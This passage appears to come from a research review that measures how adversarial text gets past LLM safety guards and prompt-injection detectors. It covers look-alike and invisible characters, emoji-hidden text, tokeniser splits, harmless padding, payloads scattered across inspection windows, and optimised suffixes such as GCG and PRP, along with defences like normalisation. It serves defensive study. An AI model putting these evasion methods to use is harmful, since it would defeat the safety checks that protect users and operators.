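The average attack success rate was 19.8 percent on WildGuard, 64.5 percent on a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 67.7 percent on NVIDIA's defensive guard, 77.6 percent on MD-Judge 2 and 92.8 percent on a Granite Guardian model. NVIDIA's defensive guard and other versions of MD-Judge and Granite Guardian had resisted the 84 public templates, but evidently they did not resist text that an attacker could keep adjusting.

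WildGuard flagged about 80 percent of the safe texts about European AI and data-protection law before any attack, so much of its robustness there may come from flagging most texts regardless of content. Over-flagging can't explain its robustness in finance and law, however, where attacks succeeded less than 4 percent of the time and its published scores imply that it flagged only a few percent of safe texts.

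Kang and colleagues do not say whose verdicts guided the revisions. If all five guards received the same attacked texts, the formula given earlier implies that at least 70 percent of those texts got past both Granite Guardian and MD-Judge 2. If the researchers tuned a separate set for each guard, the rates show only that the guards share a weakness, as with the suffixes.

### Changes of style and harmless padding

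Guards that check a chatbot's answers have similar problems. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 8B, ShieldGemma 9B, WildGuard and the classifier from the HarmBench jailbreak benchmark on 50 harmful and 50 safe answers. They then had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. The researchers also added harmless text to the answers without removing the harmful content.

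| Share of harmful answers missed | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B | WildGuard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4% | 50% | 2% | 12% |
| Rewritten as a story | 2% | 70% | 12% | 36% |
| Long harmless text at the end | 8% | 28% | 100% | 24% |
| Harmless text at both ends | 28% | 90% | 100% | 12% |

Storytelling misled three of the four models but not Llama Guard, which flagged slightly more of the safe answers. Bullet points and an added request to call the answer safe made little difference to any of them.

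Small changes in padding can greatly change how many harmful answers get past both guards. Without padding, WildGuard missed one of the 50 harmful answers and ShieldGemma missed 25. With harmless text at both ends, WildGuard missed all 50 and ShieldGemma missed 45, so 45 got past both, including at least 19 that both had originally flagged. With one long passage at the end instead, WildGuard still missed all 50, but ShieldGemma missed only 14, which therefore got past both. An operator who had tested only that version would have had good reason to think the two guards complemented each other.

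A guard's behaviour on answers may not carry over to requests. When She and colleagues added passages, Llama Guard 3 was the steadiest of the Llama Guards at judging requests and the least steady at judging answers.

### Missing data on overlap

None of these comparisons includes a table showing which attacked texts got past guards from two different vendors. Alotaibi and Ahmed report overlap for all 21 pairs of their seven safeguards, but only one is a guard model. Its failures correlated weakly (0.01 to 0.11) with those of the other safeguards, largely because it blocked nearly everything and so had few failures to compare.

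Young comes closest to measuring shared failures among guards from different vendors, reporting 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong. These were mostly role-play jailbreaks and requests presented as research. On each of these prompts, at least 21 of the 45 possible pairs of guards failed together. The guards that failed must also have come from at least three vendors, because no vendor had more than three guards in the test. Young also compared the guards two at a time, using a statistical test that counts the prompts only one of the two got right. Those counts, combined with each guard's total errors, would give the exact number of prompts both got wrong, but Young published only the test's conclusions.

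## Character changes, tokenisers and inspection windows

A guard and the model it protects may process the same input differently. The guard's tokeniser, which converts text into tokens, may handle unusual characters or divide words differently from the model's. The guard may also inspect less text at once than the model can. Attacks that exploit these differences need little or no tuning to a particular guard, so one altered text may get past guards from several vendors.

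### Look-alike and invisible characters

Computers store text as numbers defined by Unicode, a standard covering most of the world's writing systems. The Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic look-alike have different numbers, so swapping them changes a model's input in a way that a person can't see. Unicode also includes invisible characters, and a sender can encode a whole message in some of them. A large chatbot can often still interpret text altered in these ways, but a small guard model may have been trained on few examples of it.

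Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors of prompt injections and jailbreaks. Five are free to download: two versions of ProtectAI's detector and one detector each from Meta, NVIDIA and Vijil. The sixth, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, is a hosted service that returns only a label. They applied 12 kinds of character change to 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. For example, they replaced letters with numbers or look-alikes, added accents or invisible characters, turned text upside down, and hid it inside the code for an emoji. They did not tailor the changes to any particular detector.

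The table shows the share of prompts each detector missed, averaged over the 12 changes.

| Detector | Injections, original | Injections, altered | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 0.92% | 87.95% | 0% | 91.67% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 61.69% | 77.32% | 1.29% | 51.39% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.08% | 71.98% | 10.26% | 60.15% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.15% | 70.44% | 0% | 73.08% |
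| ProtectAI v2 | 15.85% | 20.26% | Not tested | Not tested |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guard | Not tested | Not tested | 12.83% | 72.54% |

The miss rates for altered prompts include prompts that the detector would have missed anyway. Microsoft's detector missed about 41 percent of injections in their original wording and 72 percent after the changes, so the changes account for about 31 points. This difference is approximate because the published baselines are consistent with a larger set of 650 prompts that still included some jailbreaks. Meta's and Vijil's detectors flagged nearly every original, so almost all their misses came from the changes.

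ProtectAI fine-tuned both versions from the same base model, so the drop in the average miss rate from 77 to 20 percent probably came from different training data. But Hackett and colleagues did not try the changes on harmless prompts, so the second version may simply flag odd-looking text. It missed every injection hidden in an emoji but an average of only 13 percent across the other 11 changes, slightly less than its miss rate on unaltered injections.

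Hiding text in an emoji was the only change that worked every time, on both sets of prompts and on every detector tested. The detectors all received the same altered texts, so all 476 injections would have got past the Microsoft, ProtectAI, Meta and Vijil detectors running together, without any tuning. Replacing letters with numbers got 81 percent of injections and 95 percent of jailbreaks through on average, while deleting random letters got only 27 and 8 percent through.

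These attacks do harm only if the protected model can still interpret the altered text. Hackett and colleagues checked whether altered prompts still worked but acknowledged that this needed more rigorous measurement. There is reason to doubt that models can reliably interpret invisible text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five models from two providers and found that, without tools such as code execution, they followed invisible instructions at most 17 percent of the time. The highest rates, 69 to 100 percent, required a prompt that also explained how to decode the message.

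### Cleaning the text first

The usual remedy is normalisation, which converts unusual characters to a standard form before the guard classifies the text. Unicode's rules turn full-width letters into ordinary ones but leave Cyrillic look-alikes unchanged. An operator therefore also needs a table of look-alikes and a step that removes invisible characters.

Detectors of AI-written text face the same problem and provide some of the clearest measurements. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), invisible characters made one detector label 98.5 percent of human-written texts as AI-written. Cleaning reduced this to 1 percent and restored 97 percent of the documents exactly. Cleaning with a table of 47 look-alike pairs altered 3 percent of clean documents, while using Unicode's full list altered 15 percent and caused more false accusations on four of nine detectors. *Reverse CAPTCHA* warns that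 removing every invisible character can also damage emoji and text in Indian scripts.

*Baszta* (2026) tested normalisation on a safety classifier for Polish. Six kinds of character change reversed 8.7 percent of its predictions on average, and normalisation reduced this to 3.0 percent. Look-alike letters no longer reversed any predictions. However, the developers designed the normalisation around the kinds of change they tested, so the result doesn't show that it would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

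According to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another paper on AI-written text, normalisation adds almost no computation. The paper recommends normalising text when the detector is in use but not during training, because cleaned training data lacks the altered examples a detector could learn from.

Operators also need to decide which version of the text to pass on. If they remove a hidden message only from the guard's copy, the guard receives a harmless emoji and the protected model still receives the message. They can avoid this by sending the cleaned text to both models. Alternatively, they can compare the raw and cleaned versions and raise an alert when cleaning has removed suspicious characters, as *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends.

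### Replaced words and a borrowed ranking

Normalisation cannot undo a change of wording. Hackett and colleagues also tried eight published methods that replace words with synonyms or misspell them. Unlike the character changes, these attacks are tuned against a detector. Each method ranks the words of a prompt by their influence on the detector's verdict, for example by removing each word and recording how far the score falls. It then changes the most influential words, checking the verdict as it goes.

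Meta's detector missed only 3 percent of the reworded injections on average and Vijil's missed 15 percent, although both had done badly on character changes. ProtectAI's second version, the most resistant to character changes, missed 68 percent. Microsoft's detector missed 63 percent of injections but only 13 percent of jailbreaks, perhaps because jailbreaks are longer, so a few changed words matter less.

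Microsoft's detector is hard to attack in this way because it returns only a label, without a score. Removing one word seldom changes the label, so the attacker learns little about which words matter. The researchers therefore ranked the words with ProtectAI v2, which does return a score, and used that ranking to guide the same eight attacks on Microsoft's detector.

| Method | Injections missed, before | Injections missed, with borrowed ranking | Jailbreaks missed (of 78), before | Jailbreaks missed (of 78), with borrowed ranking |
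|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 63.03% | 71.01% | 9 | 10 |
| Bert-Attack | 65.34% | 73.11% | 9 | 11 |
| Deep Word Bug | 63.66% | 67.44% | 12 | 14 |
| Alzantot | 61.97% | 72.06% | 10 | 10 |
| Pruthi | 62.18% | 61.55% | 11 | 9 |
| PWWS | 61.34% | 71.64% | 12 | 15 |
| TextBugger | 69.96% | 70.80% | 9 | 12 |
| TextFooler | 63.03% | 72.06% | 9 | 10 |

Success rose for seven of the eight methods on injections and six of the eight on jailbreaks, but the gains were small. On injections, the average gain was 6 percentage points, and no method gained more than about 10. On jailbreaks, the gains were one to three prompts, which could easily be chance. Microsoft's detector missed 8 of the 78 jailbreaks without any attack, so a method that got 9 past it had very little effect.

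The experiment used one closed target, Microsoft's detector, and one surrogate, ProtectAI's. Only the word ranking came from the surrogate, and the researchers still checked each changed prompt against the target, so the results do not show whether a finished text tuned on one detector would get past the other. The researchers also did not try a ranking from an unrelated model, so the improvement may not depend on anything the two detectors have in common.

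### Where the tokeniser splits a word

A tokeniser divides text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with small pieces and repeatedly joins pairs in a learned order. WordPiece works from the left, taking the longest matching piece in its vocabulary each time, and Unigram selects the split with the best total score. With all three, a small change in spelling can break a revealing word into pieces that a guard does not associate with an attack, although a larger model can still recognise the word.

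The security company HiddenLayer found that a classifier's vulnerability to an attack it calls TokenBreak depends on the type of tokeniser. HiddenLayer's *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026) describes TokenBreak as an attack on classifiers that use BPE or WordPiece. A tokeniser normally comes with the base model, so an attacker who knows a guard's model family can predict whether the attack is likely to work. Two vendors that build on the same family can therefore share this weakness even if they train their guards on different data.

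A Unigram tokeniser does not guarantee safety. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) fooled Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which uses one. Its tokeniser removes spaces before splitting the text, so it can join parts of neighbouring words into unrelated tokens. Language-model guards have a similar problem. In *Emoji Attack* (2024), inserting characters that split words into different tokens misled Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldLM.

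An attacker who can submit tokens directly does not need to change the text. Most words can be split into tokens in several ways, but models usually receive only the standard split. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) searched for unusual splits that made the chatbots Llama 3 and Gemma 2 answer harmful requests, then gave the same tokens to guards with the same tokenisers. On one set of requests, Llama Guard's miss rate rose from 3 to 16 percent and ShieldGemma's from 53 to 63 percent, although nobody had tuned the attack on either guard. However, each attack was transferred only between models from the same vendor, and a service that accepts only text would block it because the service splits the text itself.

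Operators could reduce these differences by making the guard and the protected model handle text the same way. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends testing that the two tokenisers treat unusual characters alike, and Yeung recommends inspecting both the raw text and the tokens. Neither measures how much this helps. A shared tokeniser would not be enough by itself. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma shared tokenisers with the chatbots, which is why the unusual divisions carried over to them.

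### Harmful text in long inputs

In tests by Eiras and colleagues, harmless padding made WildGuard miss every harmful answer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured the effect of length much more widely by placing harmful and harmless passages inside Wikipedia text. The table shows the share of harmful texts that six of the guards it tested flagged.

| Guard | About 250 words | About 4,000 words | About 32,000 words |
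|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict (Alibaba) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Across all 15 setups, the share of harmful texts caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts. Some of WildGuard's misses were unreadable outputs, which an operator could treat as a block. Unreadable outputs do not explain the results for Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma, which nearly always gave a readable verdict. At most 44.5 percent of the shortest harmful texts got past both of them, compared with 92.7 percent of the longest.

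The main cause was dilution. The average share flagged fell from 76 to 25 percent when Chen and colleagues filled the space with Wikipedia text, but only from 85 to 68 percent when they filled it with copies of the harmful passage. In the six guards they examined internally, the harmful passage received a much smaller share of attention as the text grew, and the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits narrowed.

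One solution is to divide a long text into segments, judge each separately, and flag the whole text if the guard flags any segment. This raised the average F1 of six guards from 0.65 to 0.82. It required 1.4 times the usual number of tokens for the shortest texts and 2.9 times for the longest. The false alarm rate rose from 17 to 29 percent, because each extra segment gives the guard another chance to flag harmless text. If a guard had a 1 percent chance of flagging each harmless segment, independently of the others, it would flag $1 - 0.99^{64}$, or 47 percent, of harmless texts with 64 segments.

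### Harmful text scattered between windows

Some small guards can take in only 512 tokens at a time, so they inspect longer text in windows. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) broke up a harmful prompt and spread the pieces through a long text so that no window contained enough to trigger a flag. They tested ProtectAI v2, two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and a small toxicity classifier from IBM's Granite Guardian family. The windows overlapped by half, so text at the edge of one window also appeared further inside the next.

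The table gives the attack success rates when each window contained very little of the original prompt.

| Detector | Pieces together, meaningless filler | Pieces spread out, meaningless filler | Pieces spread out, text from a novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 9% | 82% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian 125M | 100% | 100% | 100% |

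Overlapping windows helped a little when the pieces stayed together, reducing the attack success rate against the larger Prompt Guard from 60.5 to 49.5 percent, but made almost no difference when the pieces were spread out. The type of filler mattered most for ProtectAI's detector, which caught every attack with meaningless filler but missed most of those surrounded by ordinary prose.

These results show that detectors from three vendors share a weakness, but they do not provide a transfer rate. Zhou and colleagues built separate texts for each detector, using that detector's tokeniser and only prompts it had flagged in their original form. They did not report whether a text built for one detector also got past another.

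The evidence that the attack does harm is also limited. Google's Gemini 3 Pro recognised the scattered request in all 200 cases tested, but the researchers counted a specific refusal as recognition. To test compliance, they used two models with weak safety training and published six examples. One of the twelve excerpted replies discusses copyright law instead of the request.

Judging segments separately works well when a harmful passage stays mostly in one piece, but this attack is designed to defeat it. Zhou and colleagues propose adding up weak signals from neighbouring windows. If $s_i$ is the score of window $i$, their rule calculates

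$$S = \sum_i \max(0,\ s_i - 0.1093)$$

over each run of at least two adjacent windows that score above 0.1093, and flags the text if any run's total reaches 0.5. In their one worked example, three windows scored 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157. None reached the usual threshold of 0.5, but together they gave 0.628, so the new rule caught the attack. Yet most of the successful attacks listed in the same work scored below 0.1093. The rule would give those a total of zero and miss them.

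A stricter solution is to pass the protected model only text that the guard has inspected as a whole. A 512-token guard would then limit each request to roughly 400 English words, which is too few for most documents. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of usefulness would be large.

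## Text optimised against one guard and tried on another

An attacker with a guard's weights can nearly always find a string that makes the guard pass a harmful text. The four-token suffixes that Bassani and Sanchez found got at least 81 percent of unsafe requests past each model they tested. But a search can fit a string so closely to one request or one guard that it fails on others. An attacker who can't query the target guard needs a string that works across both requests and guards.

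### One addition for many texts

A universal attack looks for a single addition that works on any harmful text. Let $R$ be a set of harmful texts and $\delta$ the addition, and let $P_G(\text{safe} \mid \delta \cdot r)$ be the probability that guard $G$ gives to a "safe" verdict on text $r$ with $\delta$ attached. The attacker wants the addition with the highest average:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} P_G(\text{safe} \mid \delta \cdot r)$$

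The search replaces tokens in $\delta$ a few at a time and keeps the changes that raise the average. The average is a proxy for the number of texts the guard clears, and a higher average doesn't always mean more cleared texts. At a threshold of 0.5, an addition that gives every text a score of 0.45 gets none of them cleared. An addition that gives a third of the texts 0.9 and the rest 0.1 has a lower average, about 0.37, but gets a third of them cleared.

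An attacker without access to $G$ can average over a set $S$ of surrogates instead:

$$\delta^*_S = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|S|\,|R|}\sum_{g \in S}\sum_{r \in R} P_g(\text{safe} \mid \delta \cdot r)$$

The target guard $G$ does not appear in this formula. The search can make $\delta$ work on many texts and several surrogates, but only a test on $G$ can show whether it works there too.

Liu and colleagues tuned a suffix on full-length scientific papers, with a question about computer science. It reversed the commercial model Jev's verdict on 90 to 100 percent of documents in five other datasets, which came with different questions, such as whether a news item was about sport. Jev gave all the verdicts, so the result shows that the suffix transfers between tasks, but not whether it transfers to other vendors' models.

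Fitting an addition more closely to one request does not necessarily make it work better on others. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new search algorithms and used them on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B. Each algorithm optimised on one harmful request, and the researchers measured success on 40 others. The best older algorithm had a loss of 0.02 on its training request (lower means the guard is closer to giving the attacker's chosen answer), but its loss on the other requests was 0.91 and it succeeded on 48 percent of them. The best new algorithm had a higher loss on the training request, 0.13, but its loss on the others was 0.23 and it succeeded on 80 percent of them. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chatbots. Suffixes from less successful searches drew harmful answers to new prompts 71 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for suffixes from more successful ones.

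*Claudini* also tested whether attack algorithms carry over between models. Algorithms that the agents developed on three small language models reached 100 percent success on a larger model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. Each algorithm ran a fresh search on the larger model, using its weights, so the result doesn't show whether a string optimised on one model would work on another.

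### Reaching a guard that reads replies

If a guard checks requests, the attacker can attach $\delta$ directly to the request. If it checks only replies, the protected model has to write $\delta$ into its answer, because the guard never receives the attacker's text.

Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024), in *PRP*, developed an attack on models whose replies are checked by a guard. They first searched for a universal prefix that made a guard clear harmful replies beginning with it. They then put example exchanges before the harmful request, each with a reply that began with the prefix. Language models tend to imitate examples in their input, so the protected model usually began its own reply with the prefix too. This second step needs no access to the protected model.

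In PRP, longer prefixes fooled the guard more often, but the protected model copied them less accurately. The prompt also has to contain the prefix and a series of odd-looking examples, which a guard on the input side could notice. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) argue in *STACK* that such a guard could easily defeat PRP. They designed their own attack for systems with guards on both input and output, with a separate universal string for each guard. It succeeded on 33 percent of a set of severely harmful requests when they prepared it on a stand-in system without interacting directly with the real one. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how often either string fooled its guard.

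### PRP against guards it could not query

In the no-access tests, Mangaokar and colleagues prepared prefixes on four open chat models, two sizes of Vicuna and two of Guanaco, and tried them on Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. The table shows results for three protected models with little or no safety training, which stand in for a chatbot that the attacker has already jailbroken. Each pair of figures gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded without PRP and with it.

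| Protected model | No guard, no PRP | Llama 2 70B as guard | GPT-3.5 as guard | Gemini Pro as guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 8% → 66% | 13% → 80% | 4% → 59% |
| WizardLM 7B | 57% | 9% → 61% | 8% → 80% | 9% → 66% |
| WizardLM Falcon 7B | 79% | 17% → 53% | 19% → 85% | 13% → 67% |

These are large effects on models from three vendors, and for a time they were the best evidence that an attacker could get past a hidden guard with text prepared elsewhere. But the figures combine evasion of the guard with greater compliance by the model behind it. WizardLM 7B answered 57 percent of the requests with no guard, and 80 percent when PRP was used against it with GPT-3.5 as the guard. A guard can only reduce the number of successes, so the example exchanges must have raised WizardLM's own compliance by at least 23 percentage points. Mangaokar and colleagues acknowledge that the examples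 can have this effect.

The Mistral row is more informative because Mistral answered 99 percent of the requests without help, and the examples could hardly make it more compliant. So the increases of 55 to 67 points must come from replies that the guards had previously flagged and now cleared.

Even so, the tuned prefix may not account for all of the attack's measured success. Mangaokar and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. If the examples led Mistral to write something vague or harmless, a guard could correctly clear it and the attack would still count as a success. A run with the same examples and a meaningless prefix would have separated the effect of the tuning from that of the examples, but they report no such run.

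It is also unclear whether all three guards faced the same prefix. If they did, the 66 and 80 percent success rates in the Mistral row imply that at least 46 percent of requests got past both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

The study is also limited because its three targets were general chat models instructed to say whether a text was harmful, without the specialised training of a guard such as ShieldGemma. It did include one dedicated guard, the original Llama Guard, but only in tests where the attacker had its weights or could query it. In those tests, a universal prefix raised the success rate from 27–48 percent to 82–93 percent, and random token changes worked about as well as changes chosen with the guard's gradients. PRP did not test whether a prefix prepared on another model would work on Llama Guard.

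### The same surrogates tried on thirteen chatbots

PRP's choice of surrogates came from the 2023 paper that introduced GCG. That paper reported that suffixes tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on other chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested that claim on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They tuned some suffixes on Vicuna alone and others on the four models PRP used, then measured how much each suffix increased the share of harmful requests a chatbot answered. They used Llama Guard to judge the answers instead of a list of refusal phrases.

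The suffixes had some effect on about three of the other models and almost none on the rest. On six models trained for safety on human or AI preferences (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families), the average increase was close to zero. Suffixes tuned on either the 7B or the 13B version of Llama 2 Chat failed on the other version. Two other attack methods gave similarly inconsistent results.

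Meade and colleagues tested each suffix on the same 25 requests they had used to tune it, and they counted any decrease in harmful answers as zero. Both choices favoured the attacker, so the near-zero averages are strong evidence against reliable transfer. The researchers also repeated part of the 2023 experiment and got similar numbers for the models it had covered, so the two studies disagree mainly because of which models they tested. The earlier work had tested few open models with this kind of safety training.

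Later work on chatbots also found uneven transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes tuned on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which had less safety training, than suffixes tuned on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. A single transfer rate for the two models would hide this difference.

It is less clear what these results mean for guards. A guard may well be easier to attack, because the attack only has to make one verdict word more probable than another, while a jailbreak suffix has to make a chatbot write a harmful answer that its training discourages. In Meade and colleagues' tests, transferred suffixes had little effect on Llama 2 Chat as a chatbot, yet in PRP a larger version of the model, used as a guard, let through most of the harmful replies. The two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but a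 chatbot's resistance to transferred suffixes is weak evidence that the same model would resist attacks as a guard.

### Suffixes that cause false alarms

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, ran an early test of whether text optimised against one dedicated guard also works on others. They looked for short strings that make a guard flag harmless requests, rather than miss harmful ones. An attacker who slipped such a string into a victim's saved prompt template could lock that person out of a chatbot. The researchers tuned universal strings, averaging about 40 characters, on Llama Guard 3 and tried them unchanged on four other models.

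| Model | Type | Safe requests flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (tuned on this model) | Guard, Meta | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Guard, Meta | 65.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Chatbot | 54.8% |
| Llama Guard | Guard, Meta | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | Chatbot, OpenAI | 0.7% |

Since nearly every string worked on Llama Guard 3, these overall rates are almost the same as transfer rates. For Llama Guard 2, the transfer rate must be between 65 and 67 percent.

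Transfer was far from complete even within Meta's series. The original Llama Guard flagged only 27.8 percent of the requests, compared with 96.3 percent when the strings were tuned on it directly. It was just as vulnerable to this kind of attack, but mostly to different strings. GPT-4o's 0.7 percent is harder to interpret because GPT-4o resisted the attack in general. Even suffixes tuned by querying GPT-4o itself worked only 15.5 percent of the time.

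False alarms are also probably easier to transfer than evasions. Each search began with an openly harmful prompt and gradually shortened and garbled it. Some alarming words could survive, and any competent guard might react to them. Zhang, Xiong and Mao found that banning a list of toxic words made the strings longer, from about 40 to 49 characters, but barely reduced their success on Llama Guard 3. They ran the transfer test only with strings from the unrestricted search, so part of the 65.8 percent may reflect leftover harmful wording that Llama Guard 2 correctly flagged. Harmful wording works against an evasion, because the harmful request stays in the prompt and the added text has to outweigh it.

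### From a small encoder to Llama Guard 3

The most direct test of evasion on a dedicated guard comes from Leong (2026), *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Leong trained a small DeBERTa encoder as a safety classifier on WildGuardMix, the Allen Institute's public moderation data, and attacked it with GCG. Unlike PRP, this attack tuned a separate suffix for each request. Leong then gave Llama Guard 3 the attacked texts for 50 suffixes that had worked on the encoder. None changed its verdict from unsafe to safe. Some lowered its score, for example from about 0.99 to 0.81, but the scores stayed above a threshold of 0.5.

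None of the 50 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 7.1 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). That is low compared with PRP's results, though it applies to one pair of models and one kind of suffix.

In a related experiment, Leong checked whether a second classifier, Llama Guard 3, would disagree sharply with the encoder on 49 attacked requests that the encoder had scored as safe. It did on 37 of them. The other 12 don't contradict the finding of no transfer, because Llama Guard 3 may have given some of those requests a low score before the attack. They could still get through a two-guard system as ordinary misses by the second guard.

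The best single check was Text-Moderation, an open classifier with the same architecture and size as the attacked encoder. Leong had also fine-tuned it on the same data, yet it disagreed sharply with the encoder on 46 of the 49. Combining it with Llama Guard 3 raised the total to 48, and adding Google's ShieldGemma caught nothing further. The suffixes were so specific to the attacked encoder that even a very similar model was mostly unaffected.

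Leong's work also shows how ordinary misses can be mistaken for transfer. Leong tested ten attacked prompts on four copies of a larger DeBERTa classifier, saved at different points in its training. In 14 of the 40 cases, the copy scored the attacked prompt as safe, an apparent transfer rate of 35 percent. But in 12 of those 14 cases, the copy had already scored the original prompt as safe. The attack changed the verdict in only 2 of the 28 cases where the copy had scored the original as unsafe, or 7 percent. Leong corrected the count in a later revision.

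General chat models used as guards also resisted these suffixes. Leong asked 20 models from four providers to rate the risk of the 49 attacked requests, with and without the suffix. The suffix changed the rating from unsafe to safe in 59 of 980 cases, or 6 percent. No request got past all 20 models, and the suffix changed the verdicts of at most 8 models on any one request.

This is far below the 53 to 85 percent that PRP achieved with models in the same role. The chat models had improved since then, but the attacks were also very different. Mangaokar and colleagues used large chat models as surrogates and optimised each prefix over many replies, which should favour features that several models share. Leong fitted each search to one small encoder and one request. An attacker who wanted transfer would choose something closer to PRP's approach, so Leong's results are better evidence of what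 happens to an attack on one guard when an operator adds another than of the best a determined attacker could do.

There is almost no evidence in the other direction. Leong tried ten suffixes, found by a search on Llama Guard 3, against two OpenAI models and saw practically no effect. But Llama Guard 3 had scored all ten requests as safe before the attack, so there was no successful evasion to transfer.

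### The missing matrix

No published transfer matrix for optimised text appears to cover Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, three of the guards that researchers test most often. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* has a matrix for image guards, which covers false alarms. For text, Zhang, Xiong and Mao provide one row of such a matrix, in which every dedicated guard is Meta's. Leong provides another row, using text optimised against a classifier that no vendor sells.

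Difficulty in attacking the guards does not explain the gap. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran twelve kinds of attack on Llama Guard 2 and 3, using texts that both guards had judged correctly. On one of its three datasets, GCG cut accuracy to 28 percent for Llama Guard 2 and 18 percent for Llama Guard 3, and most of the word-replacement and rewriting attacks cut it to zero. The paper reports each guard's accuracy separately and doesn't show whether a text made for one also fooled the other.

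Much of the optimisation needed for a transfer matrix is already done. Bassani and Sanchez optimised suffixes against fifteen guard setups, though not WildGuard. Running each set of attacked texts through the other fourteen setups would fill 210 cells without any new optimisation. The matrix would also need controls for texts that a guard misses without an attack and for the effect of adding unoptimised filler.

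## Why tuned attacks carry over to some guards and not to others

Zhang, Xiong and Mao tuned strings on Llama Guard 3 to cause false alarms, and the same strings made Llama Guard 2 flag about two thirds of harmless requests. Leong tuned 50 suffixes on a small encoder, but none of them changed Llama Guard 3's verdict. Researchers have suggested several explanations for such differences but have tested them mostly on chatbots.

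### Push and margin

Let $g_G(x) = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$ be the gap between the two verdict logits when guard $G$ judges a harmful text $x$. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags the text if the gap is positive. An addition $\delta$ pushes the gap down by

$$\Delta_G = g_G(x) - g_G(x + \delta)$$

and the guard clears the text if $\Delta_G > g_G(x)$. The original gap is therefore the guard's safety margin for that text.

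Tuning an attack on guard A makes $\Delta_A$, the shift in A's score, large. The attack transfers to guard B only if the same addition shifts B's score by more than B's own margin. It can fail because the addition barely shifts B's score or because B's margin was large to begin with.

One of Leong's suffixes lowered Llama Guard 3's score from about 0.99 to 0.81. If the score comes from the two logits as described earlier, the gap between them fell from $\ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6$ to $\ln(0.81/0.19) = 1.45$. That is about two thirds of the way to a wrong verdict, and a guard that started with a gap of 3 might have judged the same text safe. An attack can have this kind of partial effect even when its success rate is zero.

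Margins also help explain why attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. If guard A has wide margins and guard B has narrow ones, an attack strong enough to fool A is more than strong enough to fool B, but an attack that barely fools B will probably fail on A.

Most of the proposed causes concern the push. Each makes a different prediction.

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
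| Similar internal representations | Attacks transfer between guards that treat the same texts as alike, whoever built them |
| Common base model | Attacks transfer between guards fine-tuned from one model, even by different vendors |
| Overlapping training data | Attacks transfer between guards trained on the same datasets, even with different base models |
| Common tokeniser or image encoder | Attacks transfer between guards that convert the input in the same way |
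| Overfitting to the source | Heavily tuned attacks fail even on very similar guards, and lightly tuned ones transfer better |

Guards in one vendor's series often share a base family, tokeniser and training data, so transfer within a series can't show which of these matters.

### Image encoders

The most extreme failure to transfer comes from image guards. An image guard's encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers, which the rest of the guard interprets. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, researchers slightly altered harmless photographs so that the encoder's output resembled its output for a collection of unsafe images. They made a separate set of altered photographs for each of four guards (Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM) and tested every set on all four.

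In the transfer matrix, the images usually caused false alarms on the guard they were made for but rarely on the others. Those made for Llama Guard worked 0.9 percent of the time on LLaVA-Guard and 3.7 percent on Qwen-Guard, the highest rate for any pair of guards.

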